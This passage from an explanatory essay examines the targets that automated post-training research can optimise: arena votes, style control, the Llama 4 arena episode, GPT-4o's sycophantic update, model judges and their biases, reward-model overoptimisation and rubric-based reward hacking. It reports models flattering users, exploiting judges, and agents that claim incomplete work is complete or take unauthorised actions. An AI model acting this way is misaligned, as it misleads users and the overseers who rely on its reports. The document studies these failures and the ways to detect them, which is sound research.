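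Zhou and colleagues also measured that a typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation another 26 minutes. Getting this feedback took about 58 times as long as a speedrun at the December 2025 record of 2.1 minutes. Validation loss can't replace the evaluation because the stages of post-training minimize different losses on different scales. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and under 4% reasoning, so an agent that reasoned faster would have finished only slightly sooner.

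Noise was a smaller problem than delay. When the agents retested 23 of their best checkpoints, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores in 19 cases. Across all 23, it was higher by an average of only 0.4 points. That is harmless when the total gain is 50 points, but it matters for the last few points, which took most of the money. Going from about 60 to 66 on the development suite cost roughly $8,000.

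### What these scores leave out

People use post-trained models mainly for conversation, which these benchmarks barely cover. The six tasks in *Athanor* include no open-ended dialogue. Its instruction-following tests check requirements that a program can verify, such as a length limit, but not whether the reply was useful. A model could meet all of these requirements and still be condescending, misread what the user wanted, or agree with a false claim.

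PostTrainBench comes closer with its creative writing and medical benchmarks. The medical questions contain at least five turns of conversation, but these are already written and the model only supplies a reply, so they can't show whether it stays consistent over an hour, remembers an earlier correction or gives in to a persistent user. GPT-5-mini judges the answers in both benchmarks, and a higher score from it doesn't establish that people would prefer them. None of the seven benchmarks is designed to test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, a kind of target that alignment researchers have studied separately.

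Training for one of these scores can change qualities that the score doesn't measure. In their last stage, the *Athanor* agents sampled four answers to each training problem and kept the shortest correct one. This is sensible when long answers hit the output limit and lose marks, but it may also have made the model terse with someone who needs a patient explanation, and neither suite tests for this.

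## What happens when human votes are the target?

Readers can tell whether an answer is condescending or too terse, and preference arenas collect such judgements on a large scale. The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how people vote. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. After any follow-up questions, the visitor picks a winner, calls a tie or rejects both answers. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter.

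### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour models that mostly faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports and games. It gives each contestant one strength, π, and sets the probability that A beats B at π_A / (π_A + π_B). Arena reports strengths as ratings R on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where π is 10^(R/400). The formula then becomes

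P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. It can compare two models that voters never judged side by side, as long as a chain of other matchups connects them.

If A is rated 20 points above B, the exponent is −0.05 and A should win 1 / (1 + 0.891), or 52.9%, of the votes. To detect that lead at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0288², or 2,400 votes. The table gives the same calculation for other leads, assuming one minute per vote and no ties.

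| Rating lead | Share of votes won | Votes needed | Voters' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 38,000 | 630 hours |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,400 | 40 hours |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 380 | 6 hours |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 100 | under 2 hours |

These numbers apply when the two models face each other directly. If each faces a range of other models, both ratings contribute error, and detecting a 20-point lead takes about 4,700 votes for each model.

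The time needed to collect 4,700 votes depends on the site's traffic. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled records of about two million votes from April 2023 to January 2025, or roughly 3,000 a day. In early 2025 the most heavily shown models appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the only model from Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. At those rates, 4,700 votes would take four or five days for the most heavily shown models and nearly seven weeks for Reka's. By comparison, detecting a small gain in the speedrun's training loss takes 33 minutes. Arena is busier now, with LMArena (2026) reporting more than 60 million conversations a month, though it did not say how many end in a vote.

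A lab can shorten a queue of training runs by buying more GPUs, but all the models on an arena share the same voters. Comparing 100 variants with a baseline at 2,400 votes each would take 240,000 votes, about the total that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports for the site's first months.

### What voters reward besides quality

Voters see the answers but often can't check them, so appearance affects the result. In August 2024 the site's operators tried to measure this effect, after users asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, called style control. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to a logistic regression in which the log-odds that A wins equal the difference between two model coefficients. Style control adds a term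 for each feature of style:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ × z

Here z measures how much the two answers differ in a feature, and γ measures how strongly that feature attracts votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. If γ were 0.5, an answer twice as long as its rival would gain the equivalent of 29 rating points from its length. Once the regression has estimated γ, the β coefficients rank the models as if their answers had the same style.

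Li and colleagues controlled for answer length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and lists, and found that length mattered most. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the operators later added controls for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer.

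Style control may remove some quality along with the style. A worked explanation, for example, makes an answer both longer and better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their observational data can't separate the effects of style and quality, and they proposed randomized trials to do so. Style control also adjusts only for the features that someone thought to count. Agreement with a user's mistaken belief is harder to count than headers, because detecting it requires knowing that the belief is mistaken.

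*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that arenas measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. The claim about long tasks is well founded, since most voters judge an answer before they have relied on it. The claim about persuasiveness is too strong if it means that votes carry no information about correctness. Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and the style-controlled ranking still separates strong models from weak ones.

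### Private variants and unequal access

Singh and colleagues examined 243 models from 42 providers and found that some developers had tested many versions privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main arena before its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March.

Selection bias lets a developer gain from picking the top-rated variant even if all the variants are equally good. If each variant gets about 1,200 votes, its rating has a standard error of 10 points, so the top-rated of 27 would look about 20 points stronger than it is, which equals the lead that takes 2,400 votes to detect.

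Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, tried this on the arena. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between the scores can publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Part of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions, and Arena reasonably argues that helping developers find their best version serves users.

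The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replies that the simulation uses an arbitrary spread between variants, and that the true boost is around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The calculation for equal variants gives about 14 points in that case, which supports Arena's figure. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena accepts, the same 50 tests would give about 25 points.

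New votes dilute the bias. If Arena combined the 1,200 votes that gave a winner a lucky 20-point advantage with 2,000 votes cast after release, the advantage would shrink to 7.5 points. In its reply, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 post-release votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

Singh and colleagues' other main complaint is that some companies get much more of the arena's data than others. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt the arena sends to that model, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving it. The prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of those Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word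 for word in January.

To measure the effect of such data, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each of three mixtures of equal size. They compared each fine-tuned model with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the arena.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

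The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena points out that a language model judged these contests, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to the arena. But MMLU tests academic knowledge, and training on real users' questions could make a model more helpful in conversation without raising its MMLU score. A test on conversations from a different service would have been a better check for overfitting.

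Part of the disagreement is over which models count as open. Arena said that Singh and colleagues had reported open models' share of the data as only 8.8%, when the correct share was 40.9%. The paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Including open-weight models raises the share to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs in their sample, so in practice large companies made the most use of the policy.

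### Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, that put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the arena entry.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the site tested the unmodified version, it ranked below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results. Despite its title, Heise's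 *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena did not expressly forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

The votes were real, and people preferred the experimental model's answers. The ranking misled readers because they thought it measured the model they could download. The episode also shows how much post-training for votes can change a rating within the same model family. An agent told to raise an arena score would probably find the same changes in style, since they are easier to make than improvements in knowledge or reasoning.

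### The sycophantic GPT-4o

Later that month OpenAI had a similar problem in its own product. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

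In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer by adding up several reward signals with different weights. The update introduced a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To see how that can happen, suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from the user signal, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the weights are 90% and 10%, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

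Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day.

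The A/B tests failed as an independent check because they relied on much the same evidence as the new reward: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely and led to the same decision. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may like being praised for a bad plan but change their mind after acting on it.

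OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the new thumbs signal, so it's uncertain how much that signal contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The expert testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often similar unease turns out to be unfounded. It decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

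### Arenas in 2026

Arena is now a business that sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, its annualized revenue rose from $30 million to $100 million by June. In The Next Web (2026), co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos says that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the firms that supply human labels for post-training. Its customers therefore pay for information about what voters like, and Arena then publicly ranks them on how well they please voters. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Arena has altered any ranking, and the ranking code is public.

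Arena has changed its rules since 2025. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), a developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again, which prevents what Meta did. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. It has not adopted their two main proposals: publishing every private result and setting a fixed limit on private variants, for which they suggested three at a time. Developers may still test many variants and withdraw the ones they don't like. The winning variant's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, but the rules give no number.

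Pairwise votes work poorly for agents, since few visitors would watch two agents work for an hour and then compare the results. Arena therefore ranks agents from ordinary sessions. It assigns each session a model at random, observes the outcome, and compares the average outcome for that model with the average across all models. Because the assignment is random, no model gets easier users or tasks except by chance. The first version combined five signals:

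- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent's fix satisfied a user who had corrected it
- how many attempts the agent needed to recover from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

The last two come from the session's log and need no human opinion, but they measure competence at small steps rather than the value of the result. The first three still depend on what the user notices. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and a user who doesn't notice may press the approval button. In October 2026 Arena added an index of false claims of completion, unauthorized actions and false attribution, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena revised the agent signals again in November.

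Random assignment also produces data quickly. Arena recorded 160,480 agent tasks in one week. A model that received 5% of them would have about 8,000 outcomes, far more than most agent benchmarks could supply.

### Could an automated researcher use votes?

Votes are hard to replace for tasks that have no answer key. A request for a wedding toast has no single correct reply, and the person who asked knows best whether they like the result. Voters also bring new questions every day, including kinds that no benchmark designer thought of. They seem to value ability, too. In a draft paper, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding. Other qualities still account for a substantial share, but these estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters respond mainly to style.

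The first obstacle for a research loop is cost. At $20 an hour for voters' time, one comparison that can detect a 20-point lead costs about $800, while detecting a small gain in the speedrun's loss costs about $9. A night of 100 experiments with human votes would cost about $80,000. Looking only for large gains is much cheaper, since 100 votes are enough to detect a 100-point lead, but hill-climbing usually proceeds in small steps.

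Developers with a popular product have more voters available. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in spring 2025. If 0.01% of them each cast one vote, that would be enough to settle about 20 comparisons a week at the 20-point level. Karpathy's loop finishes that many experiments in under two hours. Every comparison would also expose users to a model that nobody had checked, and an agent trying random changes to a reward would produce some bad models.

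New voters can expose a lucky score, but even unlimited votes wouldn't fix the problem OpenAI ran into, because new voters share the earlier voters' taste for long, confident and agreeable answers. A loop that kept every change people preferred would accumulate those qualities, and voters in a final round would approve the result. OpenAI also observes that a single default personality can't suit everyone, so the average vote may favour a model that many people dislike.

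An agent could reasonably use votes near the end of its work, to choose among a few candidates that have already passed tests for accuracy and sycophancy. Delayed feedback, such as asking users a week later whether the advice helped, would be closer to what people want but would slow the loop further. Developers rarely wait for human feedback at every step. Arena wrote in October 2024 that most language models are tuned against a judge or reward model that approximates human preference. Such a model can score an answer in seconds.

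## What happens when a model is the judge?

Model judges are attractive as research targets because their verdicts are fast and cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, lists Llama 3.3 70B at $0.90 per million input tokens. If each comparison uses 1,500 tokens, the 2,400 comparisons needed to detect a 20-point rating lead would cost about $3, compared with about $800 for human votes. The judge can also make all the comparisons at once. An agent could then work on helpfulness or prose style as quickly as on a benchmark with an answer key, provided the judge's verdicts match people's and keep matching them once the agent starts optimizing.

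### Forms of judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the simplest forms of model judging when the practice was new. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or calls a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for example out of 10. Single scores are easier to collect for many models, but they may shift if the judge changes. For questions with a known solution, the judge's prompt can also include a reference answer.

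A rubric breaks quality down into written criteria, often different ones for each prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule:

score = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight

where "met" is 1 if the judge finds that the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if not. A medical answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 scores 0.8.

A learned reward model gives each answer a single score, r, without writing a verdict. Developers train it on pairs of answers to score the preferred answer higher, using the same Bradley-Terry rule as the arenas.

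### Agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers show it and a person the same pairs of answers and count how often they choose the same one. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random choice would give 50% without ties and 33% with them, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

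kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At those chance levels, 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 and 66% gives 0.49.

A judge can match these human figures and still have a consistent bias. Suppose each voter sides with the majority on 89% of questions, so two voters agree about 80% of the time. A judge that follows the majority on 95% of questions, and picks the longer answer against the majority on the other 5%, will agree with a voter 85% of the time, as GPT-4 did. Over many votes, the voters' individual quirks partly cancel out, but the judge's errors don't, because they all favor the longer answer.

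Agreement also depends on how different the models are. In Zheng and colleagues' data, it rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A hill-climbing loop mostly compares closely matched models. If a judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs and its mistakes are random, a model that people prefer 53% of the time will win 51.2% of the judge's comparisons, and detecting that smaller lead takes about six times as many comparisons. That would still cost only about $20, so random mistakes are a minor problem.

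Recent judges reach similar levels on other tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human experts who had marked medical and science answers against rubrics. The models scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, and human graders agree with one another about as well. But a strong general model isn't always the best judge. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated 200 cases, and the open model Qwen3-32B tracked their ratings better than GPT-4o did, possibly because GPT-4o was trained on less Chinese legal text.

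A model judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Old data can also weaken tests of judges. *Reliability without Validity* tested judges released as late as April 2026 on 2,391 human-labelled comparisons of answers from 2023 models, taken from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark.

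### Known biases and their corrections

The order of the answers can decide a close comparison. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24% of the time, usually because it chose whichever answer came first. The standard remedy is to judge both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice.

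Padding an answer can also make a model judge prefer it. The same team took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), reward models, like human raters, favor lists, bold text, links, emojis and agreement with the user's views.

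Judges also tend to favour their own writing. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to confirm this, but *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that did, and that linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. Using a judge from a different model family may therefore not remove the bias entirely, especially if the agent generates its training data with a model whose style resembles the judge's.

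Length bias has the best-studied correction. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the verdicts, much as Arena's style control does with votes:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(z) + instruction term

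Here z is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ is how strongly the judge favors longer answers. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons with a baseline, its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.8. A 60% win rate is a log-odds of 0.41. Length contributes 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. Subtracting this leaves −0.20, which is a win rate of 45%, so the model does worse than the baseline after adjusting for length.

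Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

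The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Length still affects the score somewhat, though part of that effect may reflect real quality. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

A correction can create a new loophole. If a developer truncated its model's weak answers, the regression would attribute their losses to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of φ to prevent this. Other loopholes don't involve length. In 2024, researchers showed that a program that gave the same reply to every prompt could achieve high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

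### What optimization does to a judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a model is optimized more strongly for a judge's preferences. Human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model against these smaller models, and tracked the large reward model's score as the "true" score.

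They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one the small reward model scores highest, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even as the small model's score keeps rising. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

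| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the true score. If the small model's score were the true score plus normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain would be real, and the true score would keep rising. The fall suggests that optimization finds answers the judge systematically overrates, although noise with rare extreme errors could have a similar effect.

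Later experiments found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain from M preference comparisons and a KL divergence of K. It grows roughly as

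√(min(ln M, K))

and the formula fitted their experiments closely. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the ceiling by only 41%. Optimizing much beyond K ≈ ln M adds no benefit and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

These experiments all treat a model's verdicts as the truth. *Better Call Reward* (2026) instead checked answers to legal questions against known correct answers. As training raised the reward, accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, while the answers grew by 86 words and cited more sources. The reward was almost uncorrelated with accuracy throughout, so the result shows the damage a bad target can do but gives little evidence about when a good one fails.

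A decline isn't inevitable, because a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A judge's scores can also rise while performance on the task stays the same. In a production system Wahi describes, one prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but precision at identifying defects did not change.

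### A more accurate judge can be a worse target

The judge with the best agreement score may not be the best one for training a model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained some judges of creative writing to give only a verdict and others to reason in writing first. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the team used the judges to train writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

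A judge's accuracy on existing stories doesn't show how it will treat the unusual stories that a model learns to write for it. When the judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 961. The writer trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point, a writer trained by a reasoning judge that had no special training was rated 542. Earlier versions of the reasoning judge were less accurate than the final one but could train better writers.

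The ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter judge that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs. It was also a verdict-only judge, with the same kind of training as the ones that did well, so they may all favor the same kinds of stories. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The fall from 803 to 501 is better evidence than the comparison between judge types, because it shows one writer getting worse by a fixed standard.

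### Rubrics as rewards

In 2025 several groups began to use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning for medicine, science and instruction following, where a program can't check the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well this works by training a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three frontier models on a reference panel.

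| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| HealthBench score | peaked at 0.293, then fell | 0.316 and still rising |

HealthBench, a separate medical test, uses rubrics written by physicians, so the strong judge's result there is some evidence of real improvement. The weak judge's model lost a quarter of its gain after the peak, even though its training reward kept rising. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that were only implied, or treated a related topic as the one the rubric named.

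A good judge can still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Using the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content, so adding material was the easiest way to gain points.

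No people compared the two models' answers, so the disagreement is between two sets of model verdicts. Model judges usually favour long answers, so this bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the shorter originals. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. They also cite 2025 work by He and colleagues in which models learned to fool the judge with long evaluations of their own answers.

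### Can loss replace the judge?

The AI company Baseten, which sells customized open models, claims that developers can often watch the training loss instead of running a judge. For *Training loss predicts evaluation performance, even for non-verifiable tasks* (O'Neill and Kirkby, 2025), the company fine-tuned models of five sizes on three amounts of data to write clinical notes. Five judge prompts, tuned to match a customer's medical team, marked each note as a pass or fail. Training loss explained 74% of the variation in pass rates across the 15 models, and over 90% when the amount of data was fixed.

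Most of that variation comes from model size, which ranged from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had lower losses and passed more often, so the correlation is a weak test of whether loss can be used to choose between two similar recipes. When the 14-billion-parameter model got more data, its loss rose by 0.027. The overall trend predicts a 5-point drop in pass rate for that increase, but the pass rate fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that loss can't compare similar recipes precisely. Baseten says, without giving figures, that the relationship also holds for much larger models and other tasks, and warns that it depends on a good judge.

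In independent work, Zeng and colleagues found that base models with lower perplexity usually did worse after fine-tuning, although they compared different training objectives and used pretraining perplexity. Fine-tuning loss measures how well a model predicts the example answers, so it is most likely to track a judge's scores when the judge rewards similarity to those answers. It is a reasonable way to discard weak candidates before judging, but a loop meant to produce better notes than the examples needs another target.

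### Keeping a judge usable

A second judge can help show when the training judge's scores are becoming less reliable. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to prompts unlike those used in training. If the training judge's scores rise and the stronger judge's don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. The method also omits some rubric criteria at random at each step, so that the model never optimizes exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

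A held-out judge works only while the agent can't use its score to select changes. Even then, it may share the first judge's mistakes, as the weak and strong rubric judges' similar errors suggest. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes for this reason that adding layers of model judges has limited value. Developers can test their warning system by planting a known bias in the judge and checking whether the system detects when the model starts to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such a bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

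Limiting optimization means stopping before the true score falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that doesn't require a second judge. The similarity between the model's ordinary answers and those it gave when shown the rubric peaked at about the same time as the panel's score. A research loop optimizes twice. Each training run pushes the model towards answers that the judge scores highly, and the agent then keeps the recipes with the highest scores. The loop therefore needs its own limit, because small exploits can accumulate over 100 accepted changes even if each run is capped.

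Human checks should use new prompts and answers from the latest model, since a judge that agreed with people on older answers may not agree with them on new ones. The checks can be small. If the new model beats the starting model in 70% of a judge's comparisons, 100 blind votes can show whether people prefer it too, for about $35 of voters' time. Where factual accuracy matters, the voters have to be experts who check the facts. Developers can also use the new votes to retrain the judge, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round of retraining does less to slow over-optimization than the one before.

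An agent can reasonably use a judge to find large improvements in a short search, particularly when the judge applies narrow criteria that a person can verify. A long search for small gains in overall quality is much riskier, because the gains may be smaller than the judge's bias. The number of changes an agent can safely accept between human checks varies by judge, so someone has to measure it for each one.

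## Can alignment research be given a crisp target?

Alignment researchers want a model to behave as intended even in untested situations. No program can score that directly, so an agent doing this research needs a narrower target. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried two. One was how much a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, and the other was performance on benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy.

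### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Researchers can simulate this by training a large model, the student, on labels from a smaller one, the teacher. The labels are often wrong, and the student has to learn to do better than its teacher. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find training methods that achieve this. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The two models' main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better.

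The agents' target was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on test questions. The ceiling is what the student scores after training on the true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. For example, a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 80% give a PGR of 0.75.

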